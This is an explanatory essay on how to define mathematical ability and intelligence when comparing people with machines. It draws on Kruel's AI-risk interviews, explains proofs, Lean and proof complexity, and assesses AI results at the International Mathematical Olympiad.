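# Defining mathematical ability and exceptional intelligence when comparing people and machines

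## The question and the terms it uses

Mathematical ability is the capacity to do mathematics well. General intelligence is whatever makes one mind better than another across many different tasks, if any one thing does. Researchers disagree about how to define both, and the disagreement is harder to ignore when someone compares a person with a machine, because machines do not acquire skills in the same order as people. Computers were better than everyone at long division decades before one could explain it to a child. The comparison also matters outside mathematics, because some people argue from a machine's skill at mathematics to its general intelligence, and from there to a rapid takeoff in which machines improve machines.

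A set of e-mail interviews is a good starting point because informed people understood the same sentence differently and kept objecting to the words. Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long interest in the dangers of AI, published them from 2011 to 2013 (Gyrodiot 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). He was neither a journalist nor an academic. He wrote to anyone who looked eminent or relevant and, by his own account, followed no well-defined method of selection, so the answers are not a survey of the field. They are also more than a decade old, so they are not a reliable guide to what machines can do now.

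### From "human-level" to a list of subjects

Kruel first asked his respondents by what year they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Brandon Rohrer, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gave 2032, 2052 and 2072 but said he was guessing wildly. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, refused to give any years. He wrote that machines had been superhuman in some respects for years and were subhuman in others, or better, non-human. He thought intelligence had too many sides to be measured, like sea level, on a single linear scale. If "human-level" meant an accurate copy of a human personality, his answer was "never", mostly because nobody needs one.

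Hayes was right that one number cannot summarise an uneven profile of abilities, but we can still say whether a machine beats a particular group of people at a particular task. If it beat that group at every task anyone cared about, it would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted, so the lack of a common scale would not matter.

Several other respondents objected to the same phrase. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called it largely meaningless. William Uther, another AI researcher, pointed out that programs already beat the best humans at chess while no robot could tidy a child's bedroom. He also noted a second ambiguity, which is whether a "human-level" machine matches an adult from the start or matches a newborn and needs 20 years of training. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student, noticed this too. His forecasts assumed an adult-level machine,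 and he said that anyone who meant the other kind should add 20 years.

Kruel asked LessWrong's readers to help him reword the questions. The new version concerned AI "roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming". One reader objected that this still required a machine to match people in all four subjects at once, which no real machine would do. Kruel then inserted "(or better, perhaps unevenly)", and the edit history kept by XiXiDu in *Interview Series On Risks From AI* records both versions. The revised wording requires the machine to be at least as good as humans in each subject and allows it to be far better in some.

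That is an improvement, but it leaves out the reference class, meaning the people with whom the machine is compared. Most adults have never proved a theorem, so a machine could match the typical adult at mathematics and still be useless to a mathematician. Kruel named a reference class only in a later question, about "professional" competence.

### Three readings of one sentence

Pei Wang, J. Storrs Hall and Paul Cohen answered the reworded question before Kruel added his parenthesis. Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI systems, gave 2020, 2030 and 2050. Hall, an independent scientist and author, gave 2020, 2030 and 2040. Wang's and Hall's explanations show that they were forecasting different things, even though their dates nearly match.

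For Wang, "as good as humans" meant that the machine would process information on roughly the same principles as a person. It need not behave like a person or have the same capabilities, because its body, experience and motives would differ. He had a long-standing interest in this question, and in the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012) he cites his 2008 paper, "What Do You Mean by 'AI'?". His definition led to an odd answer when Kruel next asked how hard it would be to build something substantially better. Wang agreed that a machine with more hardware and knowledge could solve more problems than people can, but he saw no evidence that it could be substantially better in the principles that define intelligence.

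Hall responded to the same follow-up by asking in what sense it would be difficult. He suggested making 20,000 copies of the machine and organising them like Google or Apple, and said the obstacle was money, not technique. He treated ability as something one can buy more of, and judged it by the output of the whole organisation. He did not think this would transform science, because much research consists of experiments and data gathering, which are limited more by resources than by cleverness.

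Cohen, a professor at the University of Arizona, gave no dates. He wrote that AI programs had been rediscovering bits of mathematics since the 1970s and that the earliest expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules) already outperformed most humans. If the question was about a complete, autonomous machine scientist, he doubted that anyone wanted one. He expected some decades of assistants and amplifiers that would handle parts of the work.

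Suppose Hall's 20,000 copies exist, each about as capable as one good mathematician, and together they prove more theorems in a month than a university department does in a year. Hall would say that machines had become much better than humans at mathematics. Wang could say that their intelligence had not changed, and Cohen would ask who had chosen the theorems. Uther raised a similar puzzle with Kruel when he asked whether a laboratory with 50 researchers has above-human intelligence. If it does not, Uther was unsure that AI would ever have it to any significant degree. If it does, he wondered why laboratories had not already built ever smarter laboratories, with progress accelerating at each step.

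None of these people defined mathematics itself, but a few later respondents came close. Monica Anderson, who had founded a company to research machine understanding, divided the work into two parts: deciding which equations fit a messy situation, and solving them. She wrote that Mathematica, a commercial program for algebra and calculus, already did the second part, but did not count as AI because a human had done the first. So before Kruel sent his first e-mail, machines were already good at mathematics if the word means solving equations, but had hardly begun if it means choosing them.

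Michael Dyer and John Tromp disagreed more sharply. Dyer, who worked on language understanding, listed mathematics among the technical tasks at which computers would beat humans fairly easily, and thought natural language was the real test. Tromp, who studied algorithms and board games, thought computers would not succeed in science and mathematics in his lifetime, because success took too much understanding of the real world and too much social interaction. They may have held different views about machines, but it seems at least as likely that Dyer was thinking of solving well-posed problems and Tromp of everything a researcher does.

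Mathematicians still use a human yardstick of this sort. In Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*, Emily Riehl described her profession as trying to place AI on the trajectory of a mathematician's life, which begins with school problems that have numerical answers. This comparison helps as long as nobody assumes that a machine must pass through the stages in order, or that a machine at a late stage has every skill a person would have learned by then.

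### Conjecture, theorem, proof and formal proof

Mathematics has a great advantage over most subjects in a dispute like this because mathematicians largely agree on when a statement has been settled.

Adding up the odd numbers in order gives 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, then 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which are all square numbers. Someone who notices this might conjecture that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². A conjecture is a statement that people have reason to believe but nobody has yet proved. Checking more cases makes it more believable but cannot prove it. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This single failure, called a counterexample, is enough to refute the claim that the formula always gives a prime.

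A proof is an argument that covers every case at once. Suppose the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and adding it gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)². So whenever the pattern holds for some *n*, it also holds for the next one. It holds for 1, so it holds for 2, then for 3, and so on. Mathematicians call this method induction. A conjecture that has been proved is called a theorem.

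Finding a proof and finding a counterexample both settle a question, but they require different abilities. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* discusses an August 2026 blog post on this difference by Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician whom Kruel also interviewed. A proof has to cover every case, whereas a counterexample is a single object that can be found by guessing repeatedly, which suits a fast machine. Saying that a machine "settled an open question" is therefore still too coarse, because it doesn't specify which of the two the machine found.

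The proof above is an ordinary one, in that it relies on the reader to fill in small steps. A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader. Its author writes it in a language so exact that a program can check every step. Mathematicians write most recent formal proofs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, and they draw on Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems. Here is the result about odd numbers in Lean:

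```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]
    ring
```

The lines before `by` state the theorem. Lean counts from 0, so the first term is 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. The `zero` line handles the case of no numbers, whose total is 0. The lines under `succ` go from *n* to *n* + 1. They split off the last odd number, replace the sum of the rest with *n*², and leave the algebra to `ring`. `ring` is a tactic, a ready-made routine that fills in tedious steps without showing them. `Finset.sum_range_succ` is a fact about sums that an earlier contributor proved and added to Mathlib.

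According to SciLogs' *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof is valid if such code compiles and needs more work if it does not. The article dates the method's first major success in serious mathematics to 2004, when Isabelle, an older system related to Lean, verified the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers.

A successful check in Lean is as firm a verdict as any subject offers, but it covers only the statement that somebody typed. If I typed a version that held only for even *n*, Lean would accept a correct proof of that weaker statement, and a person would have to notice that it was not the theorem I wanted. A successful check also doesn't show whether a result is new, and people have known this theorem since antiquity.

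### What an operational definition does and what it leaves out

An operational definition of a term specifies what one would observe or measure if the term applied. "This proof is correct" has a good operational definition, which is that Lean accepts the file and a competent reader confirms that the statement in it is the intended one. Kruel's first questionnaire gave no operational definition of "human-level intelligence", and one respondent, Nils Nilsson, supplied his own. Nilsson, a founder of AI research at Stanford, had earlier proposed an "employment test", which measures AI by the share of human jobs that machines can do. He rephrased Kruel's question as when AI would perform around 80% of those jobs at least as well as people, and answered 2030, 2050 and 2100.

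Two people who disagree about Nilsson's version, unlike the original, could in principle wait and find out who was right. But his version requires choices that the word "intelligence" does not settle, such as why the threshold should be 80% and whether a common job counts for more than a rare one. When Kruel asked for a milestone that would show human-level AI to be near, other respondents chose quite different ones. Tim Finin of the University of Maryland named a well-constructed Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, named the reading comprehension of a 10-year-old. A machine might reach either milestone and still be unable to do most jobs.

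An operational definition also leaves out how the machine got its result. Dyer made this complaint about Watson, the IBM program that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. As he described it, Watson searched for names that appeared in texts alongside the words of the clue, and did not know what any word meant. Someone who defines understanding as winning at trivia cannot answer this objection. But Dyer also proposed a better test when he said that Watson could not read a child's story and answer questions about what the characters wanted and why they acted as they did. Complaints that a machine "doesn't really understand" are often of this kind, and the useful response is to ask what the machine would fail to do if the complaint were true.

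Peter Gacs, who worked on the theory of computation, predicted that people would come to regard whatever tasks machines took over as unworthy of humans. If he was right, a definition is most useful when people agree on it before they see how the machines perform.

### Why takeoff depends on the words

The takeoff argument starts from the premise that designing intelligent machines takes intelligence, much of it mathematical. A machine that was better at this design work than its human designers could therefore design a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same, and machine intelligence would rise faster and faster until it far exceeded human intelligence.

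Kruel asked for the probability that a human-level machine would modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, within days or within five years. Nilsson answered 5%, 50% and 90% respectively, assuming that this happened this century and that his employment test was the measure. Hayes answered zero, arguing that a learner becomes better informed, not more intelligent, and that the same is true of machines. Their answers differ at least partly because they disagree about what counts as greater intelligence. If a machine learned every human trade in a week, it would largely meet Nilsson's test, but Hayes could say that it had merely learned a great deal.

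A claim that a machine is good at mathematics can serve as a premise about takeoff only after several questions are answered in order. The claimant first has to name the activity, because answering a set question, proving something new and following another person's argument are different accomplishments. The choice of test comes second, since a test that suits one of these may be worthless for another. The score means little until someone specifies the time allowed, the tools, the number of attempts and the reference class. The next question is the value of the result, which Lean does not assess. After that, it makes sense to ask what the accomplishment implies about general intelligence, and whether the ability would let a machine build a better machine.

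## Separating the activities that make up mathematics

Mathematics has no official division into activities, and authors divide it to suit their own subject. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) divides research into discovering patterns, proving theorems and refuting conjectures. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sorts the achievements of machines into spotting patterns and generating conjectures, searching for constructions, and proving theorems formally. Both divisions concern research, so neither covers arithmetic or examination questions. The list below is longer because it has to cover schoolchildren, professors and computer programs.

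| Activity | What goes in | What comes out | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Numbers or formulas, and a known procedure | A value | The value is right |
| Solving set problems | A question whose answer the poser already knows | An answer, often with reasons | It agrees with the poser's answer and the reasons hold |
| Proving new statements | A precise statement that nobody has settled | A proof or a counterexample | Every step holds and nobody had done it before |
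| Checking and following proofs | Somebody else's proof | A verdict, and the ability to use the argument | The verdict is right, and the reader can apply or adapt the argument |
| Conjecturing | Examples, tables, known theorems | A precise statement without a proof | It is true, or at least fruitful, and people want to know |
| Framing definitions and theories | A body of results and open questions | A new concept or a system of them | People can state and prove things that they could not before |
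| Explaining | A proof or theory, and a particular audience | A text, a lecture or a picture | The audience can do something that it could not before |

The last column gets vaguer towards the bottom. A program can check a calculation or a formal proof, but nobody can judge a definition until they see what other people do with it.

### The primes, from calculation to explanation

A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only factors are 1 and itself. Finding the next prime after 113 is a calculation that takes patience but no ideas. Each number from 114 to 126 has a factor other than 1 and itself. None of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 divides 127, and larger primes don't need checking because 13 × 13 is more than 127, so 127 is the next prime. Buzzard (2024), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, recalls that "computer" used to mean a person who did such work, and that two of them, Felkel and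 Vega, published the factors of every number up to 408,000 in 1776 and 1777.

Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes is of a different kind. Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime factor, so this number must have a prime factor that is not on the list. Therefore, no finite list contains all the primes.

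Whoever first found this argument was engaged in theorem proving. A student who has never seen it and works it out herself in an examination is engaged in problem solving. The two might write exactly the same words, but the student has had a lot of help, because she knows that the statement is true, that it has a proof short enough for an examination, and that the methods of the course probably suffice. Someone who read the proof last week and writes it out again has not discovered it, and the same goes for a machine whose training text contained it.

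Checking the argument means asking whether each step follows. A reader can do this correctly and still believe that the product plus 1 is always a new prime, even though 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. A reader who understands the proof better could adapt it to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. William Thurston and Jeremy Avigad have both written about what understanding a proof involves beyond knowing that it is correct.

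Euclid's proof doesn't show how common the primes are. According to Buzzard, Legendre worked from tables like Felkel and Vega's and conjectured in the late 1700s that the number of primes below *N* is roughly *N*/(*C* log *N* + *D*), where log is the natural logarithm. In 1808 he proposed that *C* = 1, and the young Gauss had apparently found the same law some years earlier. For *N* = 1,000,000 the simplest version, *N*/log *N*, gives 72,382, and the true number is 78,498. The percentage error shrinks as *N* grows, but so slowly that it was bold to conjecture a law from tables that stopped at 408,000. Legendre was right about *C*, but his value for *D* was about −1.08, and the best value turned out to be −1.

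Proving the law took about 100 years and a concept that Legendre did not use. The zeta function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

which has a finite value for every *s* above 1. Leonhard Euler showed that it equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*^−*s*), for each prime *p*. This connects the primes with an ordinary sum, and it yields Euclid's theorem a second time: as *s* falls towards 1 the sum grows without limit, which a product of finitely many such factors could not do. Bernhard Riemann later allowed *s* to be a complex number, and in 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin used complex analysis to prove the density law. Nobody could have marked the definition of the zeta function right or wrong in Euler's lifetime. It succeeded because of what people proved with it, in this case more than a century after his death.

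Explaining is another distinct activity. A teacher who wanted to convey Euclid's argument to a 12-year-old might start with 2 + 1 = 3, then 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, then 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31. These are good examples even though they are all prime and so encourage the mistaken belief that such numbers are always prime, which 30,031 refutes. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that exposition in general is a less clearly defined goal than verification, that people can polish it too much, and that the "mistakes" in a human explanation sometimes help the reader.

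### Finding a proof and checking one

Most people who have tried both would agree that finding a proof is harder than checking one. For formal proofs, logicians can state the difference exactly. In a textbook system of logic, a formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A program checks it by going down the list. If the proof is twice as long, the work may double or quadruple, but it stays below some fixed power of the length. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. (In Lean one short line can set off a long calculation, so "length" here has to mean the length with every step written out.)

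Now suppose the program has only the statement and must determine whether a proof of at most *n* symbols exists. It could write down every string of up to *n* symbols and check each one. With 50 different symbols and *n* = 100, there are about 10^170 strings, even though 100 symbols is very short for a formal proof. Cleverer methods skip most of the strings, but nobody has found one that avoids this kind of explosion in every case.

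There is good reason to doubt that anyone will, because the question is NP-complete. In the standard definitions, given by Cook (2022) in *The P versus NP Problem*, P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For the question about short proofs, the certificate is the proof itself. A question in NP is NP-complete if every other question in NP can be quickly translated into it. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most *k* symbols is NP-complete, even in propositional logic, which only combines statements using words such as "and", "or" and "not".

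For richer logics, the reason is roughly this. Some puzzles, such as drawing up the timetable of a large school, have solutions that are easy to check. If such a puzzle has a solution, the statement "this puzzle has a solution" can be proved fairly briefly by writing the solution down and verifying it. If it has no solution, sound axioms yield no such proof. A fast way of finding short proofs would therefore give us a fast way to draw up timetables and to answer every other question in NP.

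The result requires the length limit to be written in unary, so a limit of 1,000 appears in the question as 1,000 strokes rather than four digits. Computer scientists measure running time against the length of the question. If the limit were in ordinary digits, adding one digit would allow a proof ten times as long, and a program might need exponential time just to read the certificate. It also matters that the limit is on symbols rather than lines. Buss (1991) showed in *The undecidability of k-provability* that for one standard system, the sequent calculus, no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof of at most *k* lines. A line can be any length, so a limit on lines still leaves infinitely many candidate proofs.

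If proofs can be of any length, the question of whether a statement has one is undecidable for every sound theory strong enough to describe how a computer runs, including ordinary arithmetic. David Hilbert had asked for a method that would take some axioms and a conjecture and always return either a proof or the correct verdict that none exists. Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics* recounts the history of this "decision problem" and Alan Turing's negative answer. If a program stops, one can prove that it stops by writing out its steps, and sound axioms never yield such a proof for a program that runs forever. A method for deciding whether a proof exists would therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing showed no method can do. A machine can still go through all possible proofs in order of length and eventually find a proof of any statement that has one,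 but there is no general rule for when to give up on a statement that has none.

### What these results do not show about practice

NP-completeness makes short proofs hard to find only if P and NP are different classes. Most specialists believe that they are, as Cook reports, but nobody has proved it. These theorems therefore don't show that machines will never be much good at finding proofs, though people sometimes take them as evidence for that.

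In a letter to John von Neumann, Gödel (1956) asked how fast the work of deciding whether an *n*-symbol proof exists must grow as *n* increases. He thought it might well grow only in proportion to *n* or *n*². In that case, he wrote, a machine could completely replace the mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no questions, except, as a footnote adds, for setting up the axioms. Gödel therefore kept setting up axioms separate from proving, even when he imagined the best possible prover. In *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Buss (2021) sketches an argument against Gödel's optimism. It assumes that discovering mathematics is inherently difficult, even for people and machines working together, and that some of this difficulty lies in questions about proofs of moderate length. Both premises are plausible, but someone who expects mathematics to be easy for machines would reject the first.

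Even if P and NP are different, the theorem rules out only a fast method that works on every statement. A fast method might still work on most statements, as Cook notes, and mathematicians don't pick their questions to be as hard as possible for a computer. A polynomial-time method can also be too slow to use. Cook's example is a program that needs *n*^100 steps, which could never finish even for *n* = 10.

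The theorems also don't give people an advantage over machines. A person looking for a proof faces the same enormous number of candidates. Beeson mentions that scientists were still arguing at the end of the 20th century about whether Turing's limits apply to human minds, but nobody has found a person who can decide every question of provability.

The gap between finding a proof and checking it varies a great deal. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that three short equations were enough to define Boolean algebras, the structures behind the logic of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune, found a proof. Beeson reports that the search took eight days and that the proof was 15 lines long, which people checked without difficulty. In 2012 two mathematicians used another program, Waldmeister, to obtain a proof of over 30,000 lines. Written out for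 human readers, it fills more than 1,000 pages, and Buzzard doubts that anyone would ever read all of it. Checking and following a proof share a row in the table because they coincide for short proofs. When proofs are as long as this one, a program can still check them, but no person is likely to follow them.

The Robbins story also shows how several parties can share the activities. Robbins made the conjecture, EQP found a 15-line proof and people checked it. The proof settled the question but evidently did not explain the answer. As Buzzard tells it, Allen Mann then wrote a 14-page account that people could read, and Bernd Dahn published a simplified proof in seven pages.

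### Two cultures, and separate abilities in people

Individual people may be good at some of these activities and bad at others. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Gowers distinguished mathematicians whose central aim is to solve problems from those who care more about building and understanding theories. His problem solvers work on open problems, so they mostly prove theorems, and doing well in examinations is not enough to make someone one of them.

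Gowers offers two statements by which mathematicians can classify themselves: that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, and that the point of understanding mathematics is to get better at solving problems. Most mathematicians would see some truth in both but would agree more strongly with one. Michael Atiyah said in an interview that he had practically never started with a goal except to understand mathematics, and that he moved about, talked to people and followed up whatever emerged. Paul Erdős left an enormous number of problems and many solutions, and mathematicians associate him less with developing theory.

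This is a difference in priorities, and Gowers calls it "ridiculous" to claim that anyone does only one kind of mathematics. Atiyah might have been excellent at Erdős's problems if he had wanted to spend his life on them. But Gowers also says that different branches need different aptitudes. It seems to him, as an outsider, that progress in algebraic number theory often comes from combining many existing results, so wide knowledge of other people's work is useful there. In graph theory, the interesting problems tend to be open because the established techniques don't easily apply, so reading the literature first is less necessary.

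Other mathematicians have made similar distinctions. drossbucket's *two types of mathematician linkdump* (2017), a blogger's collection of them, includes Gian-Carlo Rota's "problem solvers and theorizers", Freeman Dyson's "birds and frogs", and an older contrast between logical and intuitive minds. These should not count as independent confirmations, because they are impressions of colleagues rather than measurements, and they do not all make the same distinction, since a theory builder can be as logical as anyone.

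The Soviet psychologist Vadim Krutetskii came closer to measuring abilities. In research described in *The psychology of mathematical abilities in schoolchildren* (1976), he gave pupils long series of problems and studied how they reasoned as well as whether they got the answer. In his account, able pupils quickly saw a problem's structure, generalised from few examples and learned to skip steps. He did not consider fast calculation or a good memory for numbers essential. He also found that some able pupils relied mainly on words and symbols, others on pictures, and others on a mixture.

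That is decent evidence that calculating and solving set problems are different abilities. It is much weaker evidence about research, because the subjects were schoolchildren answering questions that a psychologist had chosen. The evidence that proving and theory building are separate abilities in people is mainly what mathematicians have said about themselves and each other. Such testimony isn't needed for machines, since a pocket calculator does the first activity in the table superbly and can't do any of the others.

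### Does good proving need good concepts?

One might object that the table divides a single activity. The first proofs of the density law used the zeta function, so someone had to define that function before anyone could prove the law that way. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) argues that proving often requires new concepts that arise "in dialogue with proof", and that provers on their own are therefore not autonomous mathematical intelligences. In a passage reproduced on the mathematical wiki nLab, a lecturer on analytic number theory says that some of the more exciting recent work in the field depends critically on a symbiosis between the two styles.

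Gowers gives perhaps the best example for the objection, although he uses it to defend problem solvers. Every pair of points in a set is joined by a red or a blue line, and the problem is to find how many points there can be before some *k* of them must have lines of only one colour between them. Erdős chose each line's colour by tossing a coin. With 32 points and *k* = 10, there are 64,512,240 ways to choose 10 of the points. Any 10 points have 45 lines between them, so the chance that those lines all match is 2 × (1/2)^45. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected 0.000004 single-coloured groups. Since this average over all colourings is below 1, some colouring must have none. This means 32 points are not enough to force a single-coloured group of 10, and Erdős established this without having to describe a suitable colouring.

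Gowers says that this argument is famous because it opened the way to probabilistic methods throughout combinatorics, not because the result was difficult or had many applications. Mathematicians took from it the general principle that a random choice is often a good one when the best examples seem to be evenly spread out. He argues that such principles organise combinatorics as deep general theorems organise other fields, so in solving a problem Erdős also produced something that serves the purpose of a theory.

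The objection is right about research and about many researchers. But a tester can still separate the tasks by choosing what to give each candidate, even if proving and defining are not separate abilities. For example, a tester could give one candidate the definition of the zeta function, the main facts about it and the statement of the density law, and ask for a proof. Another candidate of similar ability would get only the statement. If the first succeeds and the second fails, and this keeps happening with other candidates and other theorems, then the missing concept was a large part of the difficulty.

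A prover may also be able to do without the concept. In 1949 Atle Selberg and Erdős published proofs of the density law that avoided complex analysis. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) suggests that people and machines will balance concepts and computation differently. Its example is the theorem that four colours are enough for any map on a plane. A conceptual insight reduced infinitely many maps to 1,482 configurations, and a computer spent over a thousand hours checking them. People build concepts until the remaining cases are few enough to handle, and a machine that handles more cases can stop building concepts earlier. So we cannot infer from a machine's proof that it has the concepts a person would have needed.

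Conjecturing and defining are harder to test separately because the results are hard to score. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) calls this work at least as important as proving conjectures, but offers no concrete proposals for measuring how well AI systems do it. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) attempts this with instructions for reviewing a conjecture. The reviewer gives 1 to 3 points each for interest, ambition and the need for new mechanisms. A major open problem gets 3 for ambition, and a conjecture that needs fundamentally new ideas gets 3 for mechanisms. Proving the conjecture earns no points, so the scores clearly measure something other than proving. It is less clear whether they match what mathematicians value, and Terence Tao's list of the qualities of good mathematics is much longer than these three criteria.

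Keeping the activities apart also makes it easier to assign credit correctly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* cites work on knots as an example of machine learning guiding human intuition, and counts "pattern recognition and conjecture generation" among the areas in which AI has progressed. In Buzzard's account of the knot project, two Oxford mathematicians and two computer scientists from DeepMind generated a huge table of quantities describing knots, and a neural network learned to predict one of them, the signature, from several others. The computer scientists worked out which of these mattered most to the prediction. The mathematicians then made a conjecture that turned out to be false, and a second that they proved. The machine had found a regularity, but people made both conjectures and proved the second. Ernest Davis, a critic whom Buzzard recommends, thinks conventional statistics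 would probably have found the regularity too.

The knot project also included a step that separate tests of conjecturing and proving would miss. When the first conjecture failed, the mathematicians had to decide whether to repair it, replace it or give up on the pattern. A machine could do well on both tests and still be bad at that decision, so anyone who claims that a machine can do mathematical research needs a test in which it has to recover from its own failed attempts.

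## Testing problem solving and fixing the conditions of the comparison

Problem solving should be the easiest of these activities to test, because whoever sets the question already knows the answer. Examiners test it in two main ways. Some ask only for a final answer, usually a number, and compare it with the right one. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for example, candidates have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Other examiners ask for a written proof, which somebody has to read. The best-known contest of this kind is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), to which each country sends up to six school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42.

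### Final answers and written proofs

The same person can do well in an examination that marks only answers and badly in one that requires proofs. Suppose candidates have to find the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers. A candidate who tries a few cases, notices that the sums are squares and writes 1,000,000 gets full marks if only the answer counts. If a proof is required, the same work gets almost no marks, because the whole task was to prove the pattern by induction.

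Checking the answer does catch some guesses. Take some points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, placing the points so that no three lines cross at the same spot. For one to five points, the lines cut the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Someone who keeps doubling will say 512 for ten points, but the right number is 256. However, an examination that checks only answers can't distinguish a correct guess from a result someone has proved.

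The questions also tend to differ. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by someone who has helped choose competition problems, says that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar ones, and that the difficulty is in calculating correctly within 12 minutes. Its author thinks numerical questions could in theory need as much creativity as proofs do, but found such questions surprisingly hard to write. AIME problems also take less time. In a statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei estimated that top people need about 10 minutes for an AIME problem and about 100 for an IMO problem. When a machine does worse on proofs, the cause might therefore be missing arguments, harder ideas or longer chains of reasoning. An examiner could distinguish these causes by setting one problem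 and marking the answer and the proof separately.

In early 2025 the gap was very large. In *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. Such models were already doing very well on the AIME. The researchers gave them the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Human markers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about a quarter of the points and every other model less than 5%. One common fault was to notice a pattern in small cases and treat it as established, as the candidate did with the odd numbers.

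This result was good evidence about the language models of March 2025, but within four months two newer models had earned 35 of the 42 points at the IMO. People still quote the earlier result as evidence that language models can't write proofs.

Marking a proof requires judgement about how many points to deduct for a gap. At the IMO, markers called coordinators follow a marking scheme and discuss each script with the leader of the student's team. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and blogs as vEnhance, reports a joke that the leaders are defence attorneys and the coordinators are prosecutors, though he says the discussions are much friendlier than that. The leader can explain what a student meant when her script is unclear. Any proof score depends partly on who the markers are, especially when they are language models.

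### The Olympiads of 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points on the 2025 IMO problems, with full marks on five and none on the sixth. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that only Google entered officially and had its result certified by the IMO. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and said, in a statement quoted by Dawn (2025), that the graders found Google's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI tried the problems on its own. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reports that three former IMO medallists independently graded each of its proofs.

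Dolinar's confirmation applied to the scripts. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, he also said that the IMO could not validate the methods, including how much computing was used, whether humans were involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* reports that 67 of the 630 students won gold and five had perfect scores. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) counts 26 students above the machines. Both machines scored 35, the threshold for gold, so they tied with 41 students and outscored the other 563. This is a remarkable result because they were compared with the best school students in the world.

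The 2025 IMO is less informative about how good the machines were, because there was a large gap in difficulty between its hardest problem and the other five. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Chen, who rated five of the problems 25 or below and the sixth 50, a level he calls "brutal". An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, and only once before since 2000 had five been rated 25 or below. A contestant who could manage problems rated 30 and one who could manage problems rated 45 would both be expected to score 35, which probably explains why so many students got exactly that score.

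A year later, at the Olympiad in Shanghai, two AI systems received full marks. The journalist Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model made by the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 points. Huawei announced the same score for its system Celia. According to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), the companies received the problems after the students had sat the examination, had to answer by a deadline, and sent their solutions to the organisers for marking. RedNote said that the rules prohibited people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among several solutions. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) points out that neither company published enough detail for outsiders to compare computing resources or numbers of attempts.

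Many reports list four other perfect scores alongside these two, but those four were obtained differently. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, ran the tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and used agents based on Anthropic's Claude to mark the proofs. The four scores may well be right, but their accuracy depends on how reliably a model marks proofs.

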